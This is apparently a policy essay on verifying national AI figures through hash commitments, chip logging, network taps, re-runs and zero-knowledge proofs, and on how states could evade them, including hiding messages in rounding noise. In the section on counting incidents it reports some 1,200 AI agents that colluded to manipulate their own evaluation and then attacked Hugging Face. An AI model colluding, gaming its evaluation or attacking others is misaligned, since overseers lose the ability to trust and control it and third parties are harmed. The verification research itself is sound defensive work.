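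Commitments stop those 30 governments from waiting. If the risk of exposure persuades them all to record the truth, 80 of the 100 records will be true. If they all decide to lie in 2027 instead, only 50 will be, just as before. All 100 digests match either way, so a match adds assurance only to the extent that the scheme deters lying. Even in the best case, 20 of the matching records are false, and readers who treat a match as near-certain proof will be overconfident.

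For Country A's chip count, the benefit probably outweighs the danger. Officials can't control the evidence that buildings, power lines and shipments leave, so they have good reason to record something close to the truth. The size of the largest training run is harder to check, although the chip count limits it. Serious incidents leave little physical evidence, but the people involved know about them, and some may talk.

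The objection is much stronger for the hacking score and the share of research that AI did. Neither is visible by satellite, and few people may know the true values. Unless someone independently measures the workloads behind these figures, a matching digest gives outsiders little reason to believe them. Country A could still commit to them, since the record might help a later investigation, but it should describe them as figures that officials recorded in 2027, not as verified results.

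## How could the committed figures be tied to what the computers did?

Country A writes every entry in its record, and so far it has also supplied every digest. Detailed logs from its computers wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because officials can invent logs too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn of "phantom computations", training runs that never took place but have a full set of mutually consistent commitments.

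A state could invent a training run to hide a forbidden one. If Country A's 412,000 chips spent 22 days on training that a treaty forbids, officials could account for those days by making up some permitted work. Preventing this requires some evidence from a source that Country A doesn't control, such as a device that outsiders built, a chip that inspectors picked at random or an employee who decides to talk.

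### Logs inside the chips

Much of the later work builds on a proposal in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The proposal relies on a model's weights, the numbers the model learns during training. A large model has too many weights to fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share of them.

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, software built into the chip pauses it, copies its share of the weights to the owner's storage and hashes them. The digest stays on the chip, where the owner can't alter it, or goes to a server that the inspectors trust.
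2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and full copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. Inspectors receive only digests of the transcript.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of who owns which chip. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the logged digests.
4. For each digest, the owner has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. An isolated cluster that both sides trust re-runs a few stretches of that training, from one checkpoint to the next, and checks that the weights come out nearly the same.

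The weights can identify the run that produced them. Even if every weight is rounded to a single bit, one chip's share of them has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, so another run is unlikely to produce the same weights by chance.

Inspectors would need to check only a small share of the chips. Suppose a treaty limited training to 10²⁵ operations and Country A secretly trained a model with twice that, spending a year on the second half. Under Shavit's assumptions, inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching the violation if they checked about 3,150 of the 412,000 chips a year. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so four could do the work. For a world with ten million faster chips, Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors would be needed, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

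Shavit acknowledged that chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that the logging needs. The same chips also run jobs such as climate models, and nobody could reliably tell these from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. The most serious gap was that nobody knew how to make transcripts hard to fake. Researchers had already fooled proof of learning, an earlier method meant to establish who had trained a model. A state hiding a forbidden run would be harder to guard against than someone falsely claiming to have trained a model, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on the fake than the original run cost.

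### What changed after 2023

Several later designs make faking harder by having the trainer commit to its checkpoints before it knows which ones outsiders will check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides a run into short segments and publishes a Merkle root of the checkpoints after each pass through the data. A random value generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, selects the segments to re-run. *OVIG* (2026) applies the same idea to a run whose data order is public from the start. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a chain of signed records in which the weights at the start of each step must match those at the end of the previous step.

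*SciCheck* also lets the trainer delete every segment that the draw doesn't select, which saves a lot of storage. But if Country A deleted most of its checkpoints in 2027, outsiders who became suspicious in 2029 couldn't ask for a new sample.

Other researchers lost confidence in the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the US think tank RAND, notes that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020. It also cites Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in the technologies Intel and AMD use to protect computations. If a hardware flaw were discovered after a treaty took effect, the parties might have to replace millions of chips. Four million of Nvidia's H100s would cost about $120 billion.

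Baker and colleagues therefore set out six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, namely taps that record network traffic and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and espionage. They outlined an answer to every way of cheating they thought of, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

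### Taps on the cables

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the network taps could work. It assumes that the two sides are rival great powers and that neither trusts any chip the other has touched.

1. Outsiders install a tap on every cable that connects a group of AI computers with the rest of the world. The tap has no software. It hashes the traffic in batches without interpreting it.
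2. The digests leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so that the state and the outsiders receive exactly the same ones. Both sides store them and note the time of arrival. The tap sends no times of its own, because a dishonest tap could hide stolen secrets in the last few digits.
3. The state computes the digests again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
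4. The state keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and lists which digests belong to which job.
5. Later, outsiders pick some digests at random. The state feeds the matching traffic into a sealed environment inside its own data centre. There, at least three small clusters check the traffic against the digests and re-run the job. The state trusts one cluster, the outsiders trust another, and a third party trusts the third.
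6. The clusters compare their results and release a verdict only if they agree. If they find no problem, the verdict may contain nothing except the digests that the outsiders had picked.

Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts, such as the fibre splitter, which is two strands of glass fused together. The re-runs need fast AI chips, which can come from anywhere. A small, simple computer gives these chips the inputs to a job but withholds the output that the state has claimed, so a rigged chip can't pass the test by repeating it.

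Country A could include the Merkle root of each quarter's tap digests in its quarterly statement. Officials could still record a false number, but they would have to explain traffic whose digests outsiders already hold. An invented job would need matching traffic. Country A could produce that traffic by doing the work at a secret site and sending the results through the tap, but this would take about as much computing power as the job it was pretending to run.

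A tap at the edge of a data centre can't record the computing itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) works out the tap in more detail, with the aim of stopping the results of secret work from leaving. By its calculation, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching a state that misreported one record in a thousand. During training, however, most of the traffic passes between machines inside the building, so the outer tap records only the data going in and the finished model coming out. To see more, outsiders would need taps on the internal links, which carry far more data.

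A state could also try to get results past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming could hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B (about 810 gigabytes) would take 205 years, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. So the taps could stop a state from moving a secretly trained model out of the building, but perhaps not from using it there and sending out a few short answers.

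None of this exists as a complete system. Stock exchanges and telecommunications companies already use network taps, but nobody has built the version Cankaya thinks a treaty would need, with security rules wired into the hardware. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes.

### Getting the same answer twice

Re-running a job is a reliable test only if an honest repeat gives the same result. AI computations often don't, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 at each step and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which it rounds up to 1.01.

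AI chips add up thousands of numbers at a time. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order in which they are added often depends on how many requests a server is handling together, which changes from moment to moment. Outsiders could allow for the small rounding differences this causes, but a state could hide things within that allowance. For example, it could encode a message in the last digits of its outputs and attribute them to rounding.

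One remedy is to do the additions in the same order every time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab did this in September 2025 and got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a small language model. The method cut the model's speed by about 61.5%, and another team soon reduced the loss to about 34%. The method works only if both runs use the same kind of chip. A newer system, ReproFuse, is meant to give identical results on different kinds of chip, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

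Cankaya would rather let the state compute as it likes and have it record everything that affects the rounding. That includes the type of chip, the software versions, how the job was divided among chips and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size, a single whole number, changes while a model is in use. The sealed clusters could then reproduce the original rounding exactly, even on different hardware.

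Emulating AI chips is slow, and an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that it costs around 10,000 times as much as running them. Random sampling would still make it affordable, since re-checking one job in a million this way would add 1% to the total cost.

*DiFR* predicts that outsiders will still need statistical tests where operators use many kinds of chips and software. These tests can show that a model's output is very probably genuine, but they can't rule out a hidden message in it.

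### A fault or a violation?

If outsiders re-run a job and the result doesn't match, the state may have lied about the job, it may have logged the wrong batch size by mistake, or a chip may have made an error. Cankaya treats a missing file, or one that doesn't match its digest, as a failed challenge, but treats a mismatch in the re-run only as a reason to investigate.

Chips sometimes make errors that nobody notices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite studies that found about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Country A's largest run took about 215 million chip-hours, so it would contain between 2,000 and 22,000 of these errors. Repeating the job doesn't clear Country A, because the committed record already contains the wrong value, which will fail to match every time.

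Outsiders can still measure how often mismatches occur. For example, if hardware alone causes a mismatch in one of every 1,000 sampled jobs, outsiders who check 10,000 jobs could raise an alarm at 20 mismatches.

| Share of jobs that Country A falsifies | Expected mismatches | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.3% |
| 0.05% | 15 | 12% |
| 0.5% | 60 | Nearly 100% |

If the jobs are all about the same size, 0.05% of them is the work of about 200 chips, and 0.5% is the work of about 2,000. Faults therefore set a minimum on the amount of computing that outsiders can detect. That minimum seems low enough for rules about very large training runs, but it may be too high for rules about how a state uses a finished model, since 200 chips could do a lot of hacking.

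The example assumes that both sides know the normal rate of faults and that a cheat can't raise it. Cankaya wants long testing beforehand to establish what false alarms look like. Without that testing, a state could dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, or outsiders could treat every bug as a breach until the treaty collapsed. Cankaya cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning.

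Outsiders could also exploit faults. If their cluster deliberately gives a wrong answer, the three clusters disagree and produce no verdict, which can reveal one bit of secret information. The two sides would have to agree on how many such failures to tolerate.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous findings. Outsiders could first ask for clarification, then move on to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown of some computers and finally partial penalties. This seems sensible, but the parties would still have to decide how much doubt justifies each response, a partly political question that Cankaya leaves open.

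### A proof for a whole training run

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed environment unnecessary. In their June 2026 design, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine such proofs with network taps.

Before training, the developer commits to its plan, data and starting weights. An auditor picks random items from the data. The developer performs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the plan, which ties the plan to real hardware.

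During training, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step, and the digests form a hash chain. Taps separately hash the data that the machines send one another. An auditor signs the chain so that later changes can be detected, and only then reveals which values to check. The developer reloads the weights for the chosen step, repeats the step and proves that the values match both its own digests and those from the taps. If 1% of the values were wrong, a check of 4,605 random values would miss all the wrong ones with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

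Each proof can also add the step's operations to a running total and show that the total is below a limit fixed in advance. Of the methods here, this comes closest to proving one of Country A's figures directly. The running total is public in this design, so Country A would have to change the design to hide the total and prove only that it stays below the limit.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. They think a deployable prototype is about 36 months away. They report that Baker and colleagues put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000-fold, and that these proofs would also reveal the model's design.

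The two estimates are for different methods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept the higher figure for older systems, which convert the training into another kind of arithmetic before proving it. Their own design checks samples of the arithmetic the chips actually performed and leaves the heavy computing outside the proof. The 2 to 10% covers the developer's extra work during training, and they expect the proofs to add less than 1%.

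Even so, the low figure is a projection. Most of it is the overhead of making training exactly repeatable, which is based on a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips. Meta used 16,384 chips to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Large models often split each layer across several chips, and the repeatable settings available today then reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64–89%.

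Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than the Llama model, and they say failure at that size would mean redesigning the whole protocol. The basic design also does not cover reinforcement learning, training across several sites or models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Many leading models now involve at least one of these.

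A state shouldn't plan around the 36-month estimate. Even if it's right, the prototype would arrive in mid-2029, after Country A's first openings.

### Which of Country A's figures could this support?

| Figure | Possible outside evidence | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Sales records, serial numbers, random inspections, power meters | That no site is missing |
| Largest training run | Chip logs, taps, re-runs, a proof of the running total | That no larger run took place elsewhere |
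| Hacking score | The tested model and the tasks, kept for a repeat | That the tasks measure what matters |
| AI's share of research | A sample of the jobs that the AI did | The number of tasks that people did |
| Serious incidents | Staff reports, logs of a known incident | That somebody reports it |

The chip count and the largest training run have the best support, because both concern physical machines that outsiders can inspect or measure. But even a perfect proof that one run used 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations doesn't show that it was the largest. In a quarter of 92 days, Country A's chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ useful operations, so the declared run takes up only 24% of their capacity, leaving enough for a secret run three times as large.

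Outsiders therefore need an account of everything the chips did. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared jobs with measurements of power use. If the chips were also doing secret work, the declared jobs would seem strangely slow or seem to need too much electricity. Cankaya also suggests that outsiders fill a computer's free memory with random data and then request pieces of it at short notice. A computer secretly storing something else has no room for the data and can't return the pieces in time.

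A sealed cluster could repeat the hacking evaluation in 2029 if Country A had committed in 2027 to the model's exact weights and the full test conditions, including the random numbers that affect the model's answers. Without the same random numbers, the score might differ by two or three points by chance. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit, on chips that are supposed to hide the data from everyone. A repeat would not show whether Country A had tested its best model. The taps could help, because re-running everyday traffic would show which weights had produced it.

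To estimate the share of research done by AI, Cankaya's sealed clusters could run AI "inspector agents" that read sampled jobs and judge what they were for. These agents might estimate how many research tasks the AI did. But a task that a person did in a paper notebook leaves no record on the network, so the count of human tasks would still come from Country A's own staff records.

Figures on incidents depend even more on people. A tap may hold a digest of the traffic from when an AI system did something dangerous, but nothing distinguishes that digest from the others until someone reports the incident. The traffic can then show what happened.

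Baker and colleagues propose showing employees some of their employer's confidential claims and giving them regular private meetings with inspectors. In Country A, someone who knew of eleven serious incidents could then see that the record listed four and tell an inspector. This works better when more people know about the incidents. If each has a 1% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 95% for a group of 300 but only 10% for a group of ten. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, but a state could keep an incident within a much smaller group. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will be able to notice incidents.

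### Data centres that nobody declared

Taps and chip logs cover only sites that outsiders know about. If Country A leaves a data centre out of its record, the logs from its other data centres won't show that it exists. Cankaya and colleagues exclude this problem from their design, and Baker and colleagues treat it as a separate goal that needs its own evidence.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect this to be the first part of an AI treaty to fail as dangerous training needs fewer chips. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but the data centres it had located held only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government could probably find many more. Even so, between hundreds of thousands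 and millions of chips have no known owner.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the same 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip each second as before, a site just below that size could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a quarter. That is about a tenth of Country A's declared run and three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

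*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI, and may not distinguish it from an ordinary industrial building. Infrared images could help, because a busy data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes also using several years of chipmakers' sales records, along with electricity data, which governments can share more easily than most intelligence.

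A determined state could build data centres out of satellites' view. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide training runs on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would have a good chance of detecting the construction but a much lower chance of finding the finished site, although maintenance visits might reveal it. A disused mine would be far easier to maintain than an undersea site, and the state could pass off the digging as ordinary mining. Baker and colleagues note that very few companies have ever built an underwater data centre, so a state that hired one would increase the number of people who could expose the project.

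The most promising approach is to track the chips from the factory. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. If outsiders tracked every new chip from these few suppliers to a declared data centre, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. They could then check Country A's chip count against a total that didn't come from Country A. The millions of chips sold before tracking started would remain the weak point, at least until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

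## Which figures would a state commit to, how often, and when would it reveal them?

Country A's five figures were only an illustration. A state choosing its own figures should ask about each one whether officials can settle its definition before the first commitment, whether independent evidence could contradict a false value, and how long a rival would benefit from knowing the true value.

| Figure | Fixing the definition | What could contradict a lie | How the secret ages |
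|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Easy | Sales records, power use, inspections | Slowly, as the chips wear out |
| Largest training run | Fairly easy | The chip count, power use | Within a few years |
| Hacking score | Easy, but the test goes stale | A repeat on the same model | Fast, once public models match it |
| AI's share of research | Hard | Staff, company reports | Fast |
| Serious incidents | Hard | Victims, staff | When someone fixes the weakness, though the embarrassment lasts |

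The chip count is the easiest figure to define and check, but it stays sensitive the longest, because many of the chips Country A counted in 2027 would still be running in 2029. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that monitoring a state's computing could show a rival how quickly that state can mobilize chips and where its bottlenecks are.

The size of a training run is easy to define, but the capability it indicates changes over time. Daley points out that better algorithms get more capability from the same computation, and that a model can gain abilities from extra computation during use, without a new training run. A state could add a measure of the model itself, such as pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,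 after OpenAI had published its own. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Loss also depends on the text the model has to predict, so the definitions would have to include a hash of that text.

Test scores go out of date fastest. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that models soon reach the top of many tests, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had already done so on all of Anthropic's hacking evaluations. If Country A never changed its test, it might soon record 100% every quarter. The test should include some tasks that no current model can do.

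### Counting research and incidents

AI companies have started to publish figures for AI's share of their research, and these show how much depends on the definition. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company arrived at the first figure:

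1. It drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories.
2. Its model Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
3. A separate copy of Claude rated the tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of the work and people only supervise.

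By this method, AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August. If the company had counted every task on which AI at least collaborated, the figure would have been over 90%.

OpenAI uses other measures. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, each OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of AI work for every day of their own. That would put AI's share of working time at about 86%. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the same letter that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding equity, which would put AI's share of the cost at about 67%. Country A could honestly report very different numbers depending on which of these definitions it chose.

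The state therefore has to settle on one definition of the figure before the first commitment, including the exact version of any AI model that does the rating. Research will also change, so a list of tasks from 2027 may not suit 2029. When officials revise the definition, they should record the figure under both the old and new definitions for a few quarters, as statisticians do when they change a price index.

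Incidents are even harder to count. According to ai-monitor, in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Officials could count this as one incident, two, or 700. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, so an honest record made before then would have left all of this out.

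The count also depends on how carefully people look for incidents. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. If a state used a similar process and doubled its reviewers, it might record more incidents even though its systems had become no more dangerous. Officials who had to record incidents could even be tempted to look less carefully.

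For both figures, Country A should commit to the evidence as well as the total. Each sampled task and its rating, or each incident report, can have its own salted entry in the Merkle tree. If outsiders in 2029 disagree with the definition of "serious", they can ask for the reports and count again.

A government that doesn't develop AI itself would need to get much of this from companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says that evidence about automated AI research currently depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps using industry-wide totals. Totals hide each company's figure only if enough companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

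### Quarterly figures and daily logs

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range nuclear forces every six months. That interval was reasonable for missiles and bombers, which take years to build. The treaty also required notice of many changes within days.

AI can change far more in six months. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). At that pace, a quarter brings as much progress as six months did in 2025.

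AI's share of Anthropic's research rose even faster, from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Figures recorded every six months could have included those two values and none in between. If the share started at 1% and grew by the same percentage each month, it would have been about 5% in May, so even quarterly figures would have risen about fivefold from one to the next.

A quarterly record can also miss events that end before officials write it. Country A's largest training run took 22 days, so it could start and finish between two records. If officials counted chips only on the last day of the quarter, they could hide 100,000 of them by lending them to a friendly country that week. The record should therefore give the highest count reached during the quarter. For figures that are too expensive to measure continuously, officials could use a randomness beacon to choose which week to measure,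 once the quarter has ended. Anthropic's figures on computing power cover only one week in July, and a state that picked its own week could pick a flattering one.

A longer interval between commitments gives officials more time to agree on a story. If an incident happens on July 3 and the statement is due on October 12, they have 101 days to decide that it wasn't serious. If they had to commit daily, they would have one day.

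Publishing commitments daily would take almost no effort, since a year's signatures, at 7,856 bytes each, would take up 2.9 megabytes. Measuring all five figures every day would take much more effort, and some, such as AI's share of research, would mean almost nothing for a single day.

A daily schedule would also give rivals more missed deadlines to wonder about. If officials miss one deadline in a hundred for innocent reasons, they would miss about one every 25 years on a quarterly schedule, but almost four a year on a daily one. Opening daily figures would also reveal more. Daley warns that a series of reports, even of totals, may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that data on outages may show how reliable a country's computers are. If Country A opened 92 daily figures for its largest training run, a rival could see when the run started, how fast it went and when it broke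 down.

A state would probably do best to commit to raw logs and incident reports every day, and to the five figures every quarter. Officials would pad the daily tree to a fixed size and normally leave it sealed. If they discovered an incident late, they would add a new entry with the date it happened and the date they found out.

A state should commit to figures and reveal them on fixed calendar dates, because a schedule tied to model releases would miss models while companies use them only internally. According to ai-monitor, AI companies now use their strongest models internally for months before any government tester sees them, and they never release some of these models.

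### Four ways to open a record

**A fixed delay** is the simplest rule. Country A might open every entry after two years, or use a different delay for each figure, such as one year for the hacking score and four for the chip count. Everybody knows when an opening is due, so officials can't wait for a convenient moment. But the information arrives late. Daley notes that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model.

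The proposal for escrowing AI systems mentioned at the start applies a schedule to test records. A developer would run its safety tests in a secure part of a computer that records the complete transcripts and digests of the inputs. The developer would reveal the escrowed model once, for example, public models surpass it on every risk that developers track. This condition suits a hacking score better than a fixed date, because it depends on how sensitive the score still is. However, someone has to judge when the condition is met, and the record stays sealed if public models never catch up. A state could also set a final date and reveal the score when the condition is met or the date arrives, whichever comes first.

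**A random draw** makes it harder for officials to plan around the delay. Suppose a beacon is used to give each sealed quarter a one-in-eight chance of being opened every three months. The average wait is still two years, but about half the records would be open after 15 months, so an official who falsified one could not count on having left office by the time it was opened. About 12% would stay sealed for more than four years, so this rule needs a final date too, as well as a minimum age so that last quarter's hacking score can't be drawn.

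**A trigger** is an event that opens a record, such as an accident with foreign victims or a formal accusation by another state. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, outsiders could ask to see whether the state had recorded it. A rival could also make accusations just to see the figures, so an agreement would have to limit how many each state could make. No calculation can settle that limit. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

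In a **private opening**, one trusted body sees the record, checks it against the published digest, and tells everyone else only what the state has agreed to release. METR had this kind of access in its recent study of Anthropic, though without hashes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on evidence it had to leave out.

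METR had also read a private version of an August report by Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version, which said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the company's own data. A hash of the private version, published in August, would have let the public check later that METR had seen the original.

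The trusted body could leak the figure, and the salt would let it prove to anyone that the leak was genuine. If the body only needs to know that a figure is below a ceiling, Country A can prove this by answering its questions live in a zero-knowledge proof, whose transcript would not convince anyone else.

### Who keeps the salts

Anyone who holds a salt can find the matching figure in seconds, or destroy the salt and prevent the state from opening the commitment. A single ministry should not have both powers. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret, such as a salt, among several people so that a chosen number of them can recover it.

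Suppose the secret is 700, and the arithmetic again uses remainders after division by 1,009. Officials pick a random step, say 250, and add it to the secret once for the first holder, twice for the second and three times for the third. The holders receive 950, 191 and 441. If the first and third holders meet, they know their numbers are two steps apart. Two steps equal 441 − 950 + 1,009 = 500, so each step is 250 and the secret is 950 − 250 = 700. A holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret some step would give that holder's number.

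Country A could divide each salt among its audit office, supreme court, national library and two parliamentary committees, so that any three of the five could together open the record. It would also have to prove in zero knowledge that the shares rebuild the right salt, because officials could otherwise hand out shares that don't work.

This matters most when governments change. With a two-year delay and a four-year term, a government opens the records from its first two years and leaves the rest to its successor. Dividing the salts prevents outgoing officials from deleting them, and a fixed schedule prevents their successors from opening the worst quarters early and keeping the good ones sealed.

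Officials could also make the reveal impossible to cancel. The League of Entropy's beacon supports time-lock encryption, in which the beacon's signature for a chosen future date acts as the decryption key. Officials would encrypt the salts for October 2029 and publish the result, and anyone could decrypt them from that date. Country A could not stop this even if a war had broken out. The method relies on the beacon's operators not producing the key early. It also relies on an elliptic curve that a large quantum computer could break, so it doesn't suit secrets that have to last for decades.

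Secrecy law can prevent officials from opening a commitment as promised. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets an official who classifies a document set a date for its release, but officials can later extend the secrecy, generally up to 25 years from the document's origin. They can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts, which might apply to a long series of opened figures. Figures from companies may also contain trade secrets that the government has promised to protect. A legislature should therefore pass a law before the first commitment that gives the duty to open priority over both kinds of secrecy. A later legislature could repeal that law, but it would have to do so publicly.

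### Why a state might take part

A state can start publishing digests alone, because a digest doesn't slow its AI development or tell rivals anything about its figures. Plans to slow AI development are harder to start alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem that no laboratory can slow down by itself without losing ground. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's similar argument that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. This argument doesn't apply to publishing digests until the state opens a record.

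Publishing hashes gives the state a defense against later accusations. If a rival claims in 2029 that Country A hid a huge training run in 2027, Country A can reveal the figures it committed to that year for inspectors to check. The hashes can also help within the government, since a minister or auditor can later check whether an agency has rewritten its own reports.

Reciprocal commitments offer more, because each state also learns something about the other. The two states must agree on definitions, then decide who opens first. If Country A opens all 40 entries from two years, its rival could read them and refuse to open its own. They can take turns opening one entry at a time, so that a state that stops early has seen at most one more figure than it revealed. Or both can send their openings to a treaty secretariat, which releases them together.

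Whether two states want this depends on what they expect from the race. Daley argues that they may value mutual warning if neither believes a small lead would last. A leader that expects its lead to become decisive has little reason to join, even if the figures can be verified, because warning the other side would weaken its advantage.

### Reasons to refuse

Officials who commit to a figure give up the freedom to revise it quietly. An honest mistake will look bad when it is revealed, and so will an accurate count of nine serious incidents. A government that expects to lose the next election may see only drawbacks, since its opponents would reveal the figures.

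Keeping a record also attracts demands to see it. Before the scheme starts, officials can tell a parliament or an ally that nobody has compiled such figures. Once everyone knows that a document exists for each quarter, courts, allies and journalists might press the state to reveal the figures early, and each exception would make the next one harder to refuse.

The strongest objection is that revealing the figures could speed up a race. If Country A revealed that AI's share of its research had jumped from 1% to 26% in six months, rivals might invest more to catch up. A low figure could also be dangerous if it convinced a rival that one more push would secure a permanent lead. Daley observes that disclosure could reassure or destabilize, depending on how decisive states expect the race to be. He adds that a state has to consider what future AI systems might infer from the data it releases now.

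These dangers come mainly from revealing the figures, so they are stronger reasons for longer delays and fewer figures than for not publishing digests at all. But a state that never intends to reveal anything gains almost none of the benefits. A sensible first step would be to commit to the chip count and the size of the largest training run, with a firm date for revealing them. Those two figures are the hardest to fake, and a rival with good satellites probably has a rough idea of them already. The state would share the incident reports only with a trusted body.

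### The proposals of 2026

Several proposals to slow or supervise AI development have appeared in the past six months. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its single request, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is for the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It doesn't specify any tools, and Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "slightly vague". thezvi strongly endorses the request and stresses that the signatories are asking for preparations, not for a change of pace now.

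Engineers have offered some candidates. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo describes itself as a hardware firm that is testing network taps and re-runs on a rack of AI chips. It wants to verify claims such as that a cluster is only running models, not training them, or that a company's internal research uses a model that has passed certain tests. These claims are about what computers are doing, whereas Country A's record contains national totals.

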